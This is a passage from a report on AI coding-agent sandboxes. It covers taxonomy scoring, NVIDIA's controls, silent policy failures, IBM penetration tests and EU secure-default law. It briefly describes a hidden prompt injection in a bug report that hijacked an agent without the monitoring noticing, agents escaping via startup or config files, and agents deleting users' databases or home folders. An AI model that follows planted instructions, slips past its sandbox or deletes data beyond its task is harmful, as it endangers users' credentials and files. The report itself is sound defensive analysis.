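3. Filesystem: what it can read, write and delete.
4. Network: what it can communicate with.
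5. Credentials: whether it can see passwords and keys.
6. Action governance: whether rules limit what it does with the access it has, for example by forbidding it to delete a production database.
7. Observability: what record remains of its actions.

Each layer gets a score for strength, which depends on who or what enforces the limit:

- 0: nothing enforces it.
- 1: the agent's program can ignore it, as with the network block in Codex's weaker Windows sandbox.
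- 2: a separate program enforces it, and the operator can reconfigure that program from outside.
- 3: the operating system's kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4: the thing to protect does not exist inside the sandbox. A machine without a network device is one example.

A second score measures granularity: 0 means no control, 1 means on or off, 2 means lists of permitted or forbidden items, and 3 means rules that depend on the content of a request, such as allowing downloads from a site but not uploads. Fahmy also records which operating systems and infrastructure a product needs.

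The project's scoring manual, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, has fixed rules for turning these scores into ratings for seven threats. Data theft counts as "addressed" only if the filesystem, network and credential layers each have a strength of at least 2. If only one or two do, the rating is "partial".

Fahmy labels the taxonomy version 1.0, pending community review, and invites people to dispute his scores. In the TechRadar opinion piece *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments, welcomes the taxonomy as close to a standard definition of "sandboxed". The piece adds, however, that nearly all the scores for the project's 26 products come from documentation, with little hands-on testing. Fahmy may also have an interest in the results. His website lists an agent from Stakpak among his own projects, and Stakpak's Warden is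 one of the scored products and fills the gaps in his first example of a good combination. This is a good reason for someone else to check the scores, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

A strength score doesn't tell a company which limits it can't do without. In NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents:

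- Block outgoing connections except to known addresses. A hijacked agent then can't easily upload the developer's keys or give an attacker a remote command line on her computer. NVIDIA also recommends sending name lookups only to trusted servers, because lookups can carry secrets, as in the ping attack on Claude Code. This helps only if the trusted server refuses to pass such lookups on.
- Block writes outside the project folder. Some files in a developer's home directory run automatically, including the one that sets up each new terminal window. An agent that adds a line to it can get a command to run later, outside the sandbox. It could also change Git's settings so that her data goes to an attacker's address.
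- Block writes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the project. These files can contain hooks and the commands that start MCP servers, both of which often run outside the sandbox. A malicious hook in a shared project can reach every colleague who downloads it. NVIDIA wants no approval prompt for such changes, so that a person can make them only by editing the file herself.

Blocking reads outside the project is only a recommendation, as are using virtual machines and keeping secrets away from the agent. The defaults of Codex and Zed reflect similar priorities, probably because a readable key does no harm as long as it can't leave the computer. This approach relies heavily on the network limit. NVIDIA wants a new approval for every exception, which is stricter than most products. Claude Code and Zed, for example, let users save their answers.

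Fahmy's taxonomy has no separate layer for the third control, which protects the agent's settings. A product could therefore score 3 for its filesystem limits and still let the agent rewrite its own settings. NVIDIA's list is also easier to turn into a pass-or-fail test. A product passes if it blocks all three of the tester's attempts: contacting an unlisted address, adding a line to the terminal's startup file and changing the agent's settings.

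### One configuration, scored

Codex on a Mac shows how much a single setting can matter. The author assigned the scores below using the manual's rules and OpenAI's documentation from June and July 2026. They do not come from Fahmy's dataset. The first digit of each score is strength and the second is granularity.

| Layer | Default | Network access turned on | Default, plus a profile that hides credential files |
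|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Network | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Credentials | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Rating for data theft | Partial | Partial | Addressed |

The default scores 3 for the filesystem because the Mac's kernel blocks writes outside a list of permitted folders. It scores 3 for the network because the kernel also blocks connections, but only 1 for granularity because access is either on or off. It scores 0 for credentials because commands can read the key files.

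If the developer turns on network access, the network score falls to 0. A hijacked command can now send her Amazon keys anywhere, yet the rating for data theft is still "partial" because the filesystem score reflects limits on writing, even though those limits don't prevent theft. Someone who scored only the limits on reading would give the filesystem a 0 from the start, and the same change would then lower the rating from "partial" to "not addressed". Fahmy's filesystem layer covers reading, writing and deleting together, so both approaches are defensible, and two careful people could publish different results for the same product.

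The "addressed" rating in the last column may also be too generous, because hiding credential files doesn't hide passwords that the developer has stored in environment variables, which programs can read directly. The scores also depend on the developer refusing requests to leave the sandbox. The manual allows a score of at most 1 for any limit with an escape hatch, and it is unclear whether human approval counts as an escape hatch.

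The published scores have a more basic weakness for comparing defaults because they describe what a product can do once someone has configured it. Fahmy gives Claude Code a 3 each for compute isolation, filesystem and network, although its sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Shell commands in a new installation would get a 0 for all three. Scorers are supposed to note this gap, but the short row of numbers that most buyers will compare leaves it out. A second row of scores for the product as installed would show the difference.

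### Policies that nothing enforces

Even a well-chosen setting may have no effect. A typo can make a policy file unreadable, or the installed version of the agent tool may not recognize one of the settings in it. If the tool then runs without the policy, nothing alerts the administrator, who sees a policy file in the right place, or the developer, who sees an agent that works normally.

GitHub Copilot shows how this can happen in a large company. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) reports that since July 2026, administrators have been able to put rules for all their developers in one file. Copilot fetches the file when a user logs in and refreshes it every hour, and its rules override the user's own for the settings that GitHub supports. But at first, not every version of Copilot enforced the file. On 27 July, when GitHub extended enforcement to the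 Copilot app and the cloud agent, it described any version outside the policy as "a gap". A week later, GitHub listed four versions that enforced the file and was still working on the rest.

Support also varies by setting. According to dsebastien's personal notes, a weaker source than GitHub's own pages, only the command-line version supports every setting. An administrator could therefore write a correct sandbox rule that works in the terminal but not in a developer's editor. In its setup guide, GitHub tells administrators to confirm that their users are running a supported version.

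Two other problems can weaken a policy without causing an error:

- Some settings can differ between teams. A developer who belongs to several teams gets the least restrictive value for each of these settings, which may surprise the manager of the stricter team.
- A change may not arrive. In February 2026, before the file existed, GitHub reported that changes to Copilot policies were not reaching some business users. The visible effect was that newly permitted models might not appear, which people notice. A delayed restriction would be much easier to miss.

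GitHub added a validator for these settings files in September 2026. It can catch errors such as a missing comma or a misspelled name before anyone relies on the file, but it can't show that every laptop runs a version that supports the rule, or that the rule expresses what the administrator meant. To find that out, someone has to attempt a forbidden action on an ordinary employee's computer.

Tool makers could prevent many silent failures by making the agent refuse to start when it can't read its policy or doesn't recognize a setting. But each new setting would then lock out everyone with an older version. Administrators could limit this by marking a few security settings as essential, so that the agent stops only if it doesn't recognize one of those.

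### Two penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorized attack made to find weaknesses. A team at IBM Research tested two proprietary agent products this way in 2025 and published the results in 2026 in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*. One product analyzed bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. The other let customers build and publish their own agents.

In both cases the testers were able to run their own code on the servers that hosted the agents. The containers did not restrict outgoing connections and gave access to internal resources the agents didn't need. In the second product, data also remained in storage after a session, so one customer might have been able to see another's files.

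For security, the developers had relied on user approval, on filters that compared commands with lists of permitted and forbidden text, and on cloud systems that already hosted ordinary applications. The team behind the bug-fixing agent argued that users who assigned it a bug report had consented to everything it then did. But an attacker could hide instructions in a report that the agent would read and the user wouldn't see. The company's monitoring also failed to flag the attack, because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

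In the tests, the first product's container, command filter and monitoring did not keep the attackers out, though someone scoring the product from its documentation might have given it credit for all three. Two products are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are, and both may have improved since 2025. The testers had also seen the first product's source code, though they say this only saved time.

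### What a score can miss

Scores go out of date quickly. According to *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, a warning to administrators from the consultancy Convective, GitHub planned to start turning on Copilot features on 22 October 2026 for business customers who had never configured them. A score from early October might not describe the same customer's setup in November. Fahmy's project includes a probe, a small program that tests a sandbox's limits from inside. A company can rerun it after every update, which makes it more useful over time than a published table.

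The probe can't detect monitoring outside the sandbox, and it can't score the credential layer if the test environment contains no secrets. It may also give an ordinary locked-down container a high score for action governance even if the container has no rules about actions.

A scoring system can also give credit for features that are easy to identify, such as the type of mechanism. Under the manual's rules, the first version of Claude Cowork would probably have been rated "addressed" for data theft, despite the upload route that PromptArmor found through Anthropic's own service. The granularity scale distinguishes a list of permitted sites from a rule about the content of each request, but the threat ratings use only strength. If the ratings also required a granularity of 3 for the network, they would have caught this weakness but marked down many products whose allowlists are safe.

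The most serious gap is that a probe inside the sandbox can't observe whether trusted software outside it, such as a code editor or Git, later runs a file that the agent wrote. NVIDIA's ban on changing configuration files covers part of this problem. To test the rest, someone would have to let the agent write a harmless script where an outside program might run it, use that program as a developer normally would, and check whether the script ran. This takes far more work than reading a settings page, and each combination of editor and agent needs its own test.

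Writing in TechRadar, Coder's chief executive points out two further omissions in the taxonomy. It has no layer for what happens after a sandbox fails, such as an automatic shutdown or the replacement of stolen passwords. Its observability score measures the quality of the logs but not how soon a person notices a problem. Good logs alone would not have shortened the months it took to discover the incidents in Irregular's tests.

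### Who could run the tests

Companies that use agents can do much of this themselves. They don't need the maker's cooperation to test a tool that runs on a laptop, and the attempts based on NVIDIA's list need only a spare machine and harmless test data. They can use Fahmy's probe or *sandbox-probe*, a tool from the consultancy ControlPlane that tests agent sandboxes. A company that runs such checks learns about its own configuration, which matters more to it than a general score.

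Small companies and individual users need someone to test sandboxes for them. University researchers would be good candidates because they can publish an unfavorable result without losing a customer. Staufer and colleagues already have a method for comparing 30 agents and could add practical tests for the ones that run locally. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute have the technical skill and more authority than university researchers to ask for access. They would also need to check their own test environments, given the harm that Claude Mythos 5 caused during the institute's test in July 2026.

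Cloud products are harder for outsiders to test. A customer can run a probe inside the sandbox but can't inspect the servers around it, and attacking those servers without permission may be illegal. IBM's team had an isolated copy of the bug-fixing agent to attack, but most outside researchers could get such a copy only from the product's maker.

Independent testers would also need an agreed method, and none exists yet. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 measures that cover far more than sandboxes. It is an early draft by China Mobile employees and has not been adopted as a standard.

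If the tool maker pays for the test, the terms of publication matter as much as the tester's skill. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot had an outside firm attack its Breeze agents but released neither the method nor the results, so a buyer can't tell whether the firm tested the default settings or whether any attack succeeded. A useful report would name the version tested, cover both the default and the maker's recommended settings, and list the attacks that succeeded. The maker would also have to agree to publication before knowing the results.

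## European law: secure defaults as a duty of the tool maker

The proposals for testing sandboxes have no legal force, so a tool maker can ignore a bad score. Two European laws are binding. The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), will require makers of software and connected devices to deliver them with secure defaults from 11 December 2027. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products and counts software as a product.

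The EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and public authorities enforce it through orders and fines. The directive takes effect through national laws, and injured people enforce it in court. A tool maker could therefore be fined for an unsafe default that harmed nobody, or owe damages to a user even if no authority ever contacted it.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or a network. The manufacturer is whoever markets the product under its own name, even if it charges nothing. This makes Anthropic the manufacturer of Claude Code and OpenAI the manufacturer of Codex. Although both companies are American, they have to comply if they supply these products in the EU.

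Among other security properties, Annex I requires a product to reach the market "with a secure by default configuration", including a way to reset it to its original state. The only exception is for tailor-made products, where the manufacturer and a business customer can agree on something else. The preamble limits the exception to products fitted to a particular purpose for a particular customer. An ordinary enterprise subscription would probably not qualify, because every customer gets the same software.

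The reset could be especially useful for agent tools, whose permissions tend to widen as users approve hosts and commands. A user could clear months of saved approvals in one step, though this helps only if the original state was safe.

Annex I requires other properties that matter for agents. A product must protect data, commands and settings from changes the user has not authorized. It must limit the ways an attacker can get in and reduce the impact of an incident, which is the main purpose of a sandbox. It must also record relevant internal activity, unless the user opts out.

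All these properties apply "where applicable", and the manufacturer decides which ones do through a risk assessment:

1. It analyzes the risks of the intended use and of any reasonably foreseeable use, taking into account the environment in which the product runs and what needs protection there.
2. It records which requirements apply and how the product meets them.
3. If a requirement does not apply, it justifies this in writing. According to the preamble, it should still address any related risk in another way, for example by warning users or limiting the product to trusted environments.
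4. It updates the assessment during the support period, which normally lasts at least five years.

For a coding agent, the things to protect would include the SSH keys and cloud passwords on a developer's laptop. Foreseeable use would include approval fatigue. Anthropic has published evidence of this fatigue, so it could hardly leave it out of its assessment.

Manufacturers of most products can assess conformity themselves. The Act sets stricter procedures for two classes of "important" products, which include certain products such as browsers, password managers and operating systems. Agent tools are not listed, though a browser with a built-in agent presumably still counts as a browser. Software that runs virtual machines is in the stricter class. A product that includes such software does not automatically fall into that class, so a company that sells a virtual-machine sandbox could face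 a tougher assessment than the maker of the agent inside it.

### Reporting since September 2026

The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. They also cover products that were already on the market. A manufacturer has to report two kinds of event to its national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

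- An actively exploited vulnerability, which means there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used a weakness in the product without the system owner's permission.
- A severe incident that affects the product's security. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who slips malicious code into the channel for security updates.

In both cases the manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, and the final report on an incident within a month of the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

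A criminal might hide a prompt injection in a code file and use it to steal passwords through an agent tool. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include the weakness exploited here. A company that normally rejects prompt injection reports under its security policy probably could not rely on that policy in this case. PromptArmor's demonstration of file theft through Claude Cowork would not have required a report, because the Act exempts weaknesses that researchers find in good-faith testing.

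It is less clear whether a manufacturer has to report an agent's own mistakes. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, no attacker was involved, so there was no actively exploited vulnerability. The definition of a severe incident could cover the loss of important data, but the preamble describes such incidents as affecting the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance. On that reading, the manufacturer would not have to report a similar deletion today. Manufacturers and users can still report it voluntarily.

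### The main duties and the fines

The requirement for secure defaults applies from 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. The preamble's example of a substantial modification is a feature update that changes what a product does and increases its risk. Agent tools often get such updates, so their exemption will probably be short. A feature like Claude Code's mods, which run their own code outside the sandbox, could well count as a substantial modification if it were added after that date.

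A manufacturer that breaks the Annex I requirements or the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €600 million. When setting a fine, authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how large the company is. Manufacturers must also correct, withdraw or recall a product that does not comply.

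### Which agent tools the Act covers

| Agent tool or supplier | Does the secure-default duty apply? |
|---|---|
| Program that a company supplies for installation, such as Claude Code or Codex | Yes |
| The same company's cloud service, if the program needs it to work | Yes, as part of the product |
| Agent that people use only through a website | Probably not |
| Free open-source project with no commercial activity | No |
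| Foundation that supports such a project for commercial use | No, but lighter duties apply |
| Company that sells its own version of an open-source agent | Yes |

Under the Act, whether a cloud service counts as part of an installed product depends on who designed the service and whether the product needs it. Claude Code can't work without a model, so Anthropic's model service is part of the product. If a user connects Zed to another company's model, Zed isn't responsible for that company's service.

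The EU Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover an agent that runs entirely on a website. Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?*, a legal commentary on the Commission's July 2026 guidance, concludes that the Act doesn't cover a web app that people only open in a browser. The same sandbox on the same servers could therefore be subject to the Act when a customer uses it through a desktop app but not through a website. Another EU law, on the security of networks and information systems, applies to medium-sized and large cloud providers. It covers how providers manage their own security risks, so it is a weaker basis for demanding a particular default from an agent.

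An open-source license does not exempt a product from the Act. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line tool but earns money from the service behind it. Under the preamble, supply can be commercial if the maker charges for support beyond its costs, uses the software as a platform for selling other services, or requires personal data for purposes unrelated to the software's security or compatibility. Donations above the cost of the work can also count, unless the maker does not intend to make a profit.

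The Act has a separate category, "open-source software stewards", for organizations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use but aren't its manufacturer. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities can't fine stewards. According to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, all of a steward's duties, including reporting, apply from 11 December 2027.

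OpenClaw would probably fall under these lighter rules once its foundation is in place, provided that nobody earns money from the project in a way that makes the foundation a manufacturer. The foundation could then keep the sandbox off by default. A company that sells a packaged version in the EU would have the full duties, including checking that open-source components do not weaken its product. The company could not excuse an unsafe default because OpenClaw's volunteers had chosen it.

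### Can a sandbox that is off count as a secure default?

The Act does not define a "secure by default configuration" or mention sandboxes for agents. A default configuration arguably consists of the settings a product arrives with, so it does not include a protection that the user must find and turn on. This is the most direct argument against leaving the sandbox off by default. The preamble also allows manufacturers to depart from the security requirements only for tailor-made products, which suggests that ordinary users shouldn't have to secure a product themselves.

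An authority could strengthen this argument with the tool maker's own statements. For example, it could quote Anthropic's view that its classifier is no substitute for a sandbox, and ask why Claude Code can't start with a sandbox on a Mac, as Codex and Zed do.

In the tool maker's favor, the Act requires a level of security appropriate to the risks, and its preamble calls for requirements that don't depend on a particular technology. A classifier, permission prompts and limits on file editing might together reach that level. The Act also calls for automatic security updates "enabled as a default setting" where applicable, but has no such wording for every other protection, which suggests that lawmakers didn't mean to require every security feature to be on by default.

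A tool maker can also argue that a sandbox on by default would drive users to bypass all permission checks. The risk assessment is the right place to support this factual claim. Anthropic could, for example, turn the sandbox on for a random group of new users and measure how many later switch off all protection.

On balance, an optional sandbox is not automatically a breach, but the tool maker needs evidence that its other protections are good enough. Claude Code at least has its classifier, while the maker of a commercial product with OpenClaw's defaults would have very little evidence to offer. A sandbox that silently fails to start after the user has turned it on is also hard to justify.

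The guidance that the Commission published on 27 July 2026 doesn't settle the question. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Guidance on implementation of Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as non-binding. The Act's list of topics that such guidance must cover includes cloud processing, open-source software and substantial modification, but not secure defaults.

Technical standards could help more. If a product meets a harmonized standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A first standard to support the Act has appeared, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. To resolve the dispute over sandboxes, a standard would have to specify what an agent may access by default, because the Act already requires secure defaults in general terms.

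Outsiders may also find it hard to learn how a tool maker has justified its choice. The risk assessment is part of the technical documentation, which authorities can demand but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish. But users have a right to instructions for secure use and to information about foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks.

### What the Product Liability Directive adds

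Under the directive, a person who claims compensation for damage from a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), a chart for the privacy association IAPP, lists software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers. An agent that runs only on a website could therefore fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act and still be subject to the directive.

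A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the maker presents the product, with its instructions
- reasonably foreseeable use
- the needs of the people it is intended for
- the effect of any ability to learn or gain new features
- safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements.

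An agent for office workers may therefore have to be safer out of the box than one for programmers. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so showing that a competitor turns its sandbox on by default would not be enough to prove a defect.

Proving a defect in an AI model could be very difficult for an ordinary person. The directive helps her in two ways. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs and the risk assessment. In some situations the court also has to presume a defect, though the company can rebut the presumption:

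- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect is likely.

The compensation covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The word "exclusively" appears only in the rule on property, so a laptop used both privately and professionally is covered, but a file used both ways may not be.

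A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability toward the injured person, so it cannot shift the whole risk to a private user by contract, as a cloud provider might try to do under the shared responsibility model. A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the user was also at fault. A third party's actions don't reduce the tool maker's liability, so if an attacker's prompt injection and a defect in the agent tool both contributed to the damage, the tool maker owes the full amount.

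Free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which protects volunteers. But a company that builds such software into its own product is also liable for defects in that component.

### When the directive starts to apply

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither the old law nor the new one. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) fixed this and appeared in the Official Journal in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

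Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary national laws. If a state is late, people there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a case against a private company. They depend on existing national law, which courts have to interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The rules will also differ somewhat between states that meet the deadline. National law decides whether a victim is compensated for non-material loss. The directive excuses manufacturers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered while the product was under the manufacturer's control, but a state may hold them liable anyway.

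The secure-default requirement applies only from December 2027, so for the first year claimants can't use it to show that a new product broke the law. They can still argue that an agent without an active sandbox is less safe than a person is entitled to expect.

### A deleted home folder

Suppose a retired teacher installs a new coding agent in March 2028 to build a website about her family's history. The agent's sandbox is off by default. She asks the agent to remove some temporary files, but it gets a path wrong. A classifier approves the command, and the command deletes her entire home folder, including twenty years of photos. The sandbox would have blocked the command because the folder is outside the project.

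Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a national authority could demand the risk assessment, check how the company justified its default and order a change. It could also impose a fine, but the teacher would receive none of it.

She would have to claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive. She could argue that the default broke the Cyber Resilience Act and that the court should therefore presume a defect. The company might reply that the Act's requirements protect against attacks, while this was an accident. She could answer that the Act defines cybersecurity risk in terms of loss or disruption from an incident, without requiring an attacker. The outcome is hard to predict.

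She may find it easier to leave the sandbox out of the argument. An agent that deletes a home folder when asked to remove temporary files has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, which also leads to a presumption of defect. If the company points to a warning that agents make mistakes, a court could consider it when deciding what safety she was entitled to expect, but the company can't use it to waive liability.

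Even if she wins, the compensation may be small. The directive covers all material losses, such as the bill from a data recovery service, but family photos have little market value. Any compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. If she can restore everything from a free backup, she has almost no loss that a court could compensate.

The result changes with the user:

| Who lost the folder | Private photos | Work files |
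|---|---|---|
| Private user | Covered, if the product was defective | None in this example |
| Freelancer who uses one laptop for everything | Covered, if the product was defective | Not covered |
| Company | The company has no claim, but an employee may have one for her own photos | Not covered |

The freelancer could claim under the directive for her photos, but not for a client's website deleted by the same command. For the website, she would have to rely on her contract with the tool maker or on other national rules. The company would have to do the same for all its files, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. The directive therefore does not cover Lemkin's business contacts, PocketOS's reservations or most other data that coding agents handle at work.

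If the tool had arrived with its sandbox on and the teacher had turned it off, she would find it harder to prove a defect, since the delivered product would have prevented the loss. The court could also treat her decision as fault and reduce the compensation, possibly to nothing. Much would depend on how she turned it off. If she opened the settings, read that the agent could then delete any of her files and confirmed her choice, most of the responsibility is probably hers. But if she answered "always" to a question about one command and the tool removed the sandbox for every later command, she could argue that the design of the prompt was defective, because her misunderstanding was foreseeable. Zed's documentation suggests this may happen in Zed.

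The directive protects users less if an agent leaks data instead of deleting it, though theft may be the greater worry for someone deciding whether to turn on a sandbox. If the agent had uploaded the teacher's passwords to a stranger but left her files intact, no data would have been destroyed or corrupted, and money the stranger later took from her bank account would not be on the list of compensable damage. She might have a claim under data protection law or national liability rules.

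### The United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires software to have secure defaults. California requires reasonable security features in connected devices, but that law concerns physical objects. If the teacher lived in the United States, her claim would depend largely on the tool's terms of service and state law. Software companies commonly disclaim warranties and limit damages, often to the fees a customer has paid. Courts enforce many such terms, especially between businesses, although some states restrict them for consumers. Product liability claims are also difficult when the only loss is financial. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security, which gives them some reason to describe an advertised sandbox accurately.

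Government guidance on defaults is voluntary. Since 2023, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has asked software makers to turn on the most important protections before delivery. It suggested replacing the usual "hardening guide", which explains how to make a product safer, with a "loosening guide" that explains the risks of turning protections off. Under this approach, Claude Code would start with the sandbox on, and its documentation would explain what a user gives up without it. Anthropic's documentation currently explains how to turn the sandbox on and close its gaps.

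In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure AI agents, including how to limit and monitor the environments in which they run. In February it announced an initiative on standards for agents. Neither step obliges a tool maker to change a default. Voluntary standards can still matter if government agencies or large companies write them into purchasing contracts, or if a court uses them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

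The American approach lets companies try different defaults and respond quickly when one causes trouble, as Zed did by turning its sandbox on in August 2026. It works less well for people who can't negotiate a contract or judge a product's settings. European rules may help some of them, since a tool maker that has to change a default for Europe may find it simpler to change it everywhere, though it could also deliver a different configuration in each region.

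### Cost and innovation

ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act* quotes objections from two suppliers, neither of which makes agent tools. Ilkka Turunen of Sonatype, which sells software for managing components, says that an average product relies on more than 180 outside components, and that a manufacturer that has to work out during an incident which products contain a faulty component will find the reporting deadlines "nearly impossible to meet". Andrew Longhurst of Wittenstein High Integrity Systems is concerned about companies that have to secure a component before they know where customers will use it.

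Turunen's objection also supports keeping a list of components before anything goes wrong, which the Act will require. The first warning is short, and small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Longhurst's concern applies more directly to agent tools, whose makers can't know what is on a user's laptop. However, the risk assessment only has to cover foreseeable uses, and storing passwords on a developer's laptop is clearly foreseeable. When a maker can't tell a risky laptop from a harmless one, it can start with tighter limits and let users relax them.

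Agent tool makers could also object that the paperwork will slow down products that change every week. The Act partly allows for this by letting companies release unfinished software for testing if they label it clearly and limit the period. Both Claude Code's sandbox and Claude Cowork began as previews. But the allowance lasts only as long as testing requires, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by calling a widely sold agent a preview for years.

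Liability could discourage innovation more than paperwork does. If a company has to pay for a model's unpredictable mistakes, it might withhold useful features from European customers. The defense for undiscoverable defects would rarely help, because tool makers already know that agents delete the wrong files and follow planted instructions. But the directive excludes professional data and claims by companies, and therefore most of the expensive losses a coding agent is likely to cause. Makers of agents for private users have more reason to worry, and their customers are the least able to protect themselves.

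Vincent Lomba of Alcatel-Lucent Enterprise, a supplier with an interest in the outcome, predicted to ITPro that building in security from the design phase will give European companies an advantage. There is better evidence on the cost of secure defaults. OpenAI had to build its own Windows sandbox, which a smaller company might not have been able to afford.

The strongest objection is that the Act is vague. A tool maker that wants to comply can't be sure whether a classifier without a sandbox is enough, and it risks a large fine if an authority later decides it isn't. A detailed rule would remove this uncertainty but could become outdated as agents change. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty before December 2027 by publishing a few worked examples for agents, including one with an optional sandbox and one in which the sandbox fails to start.
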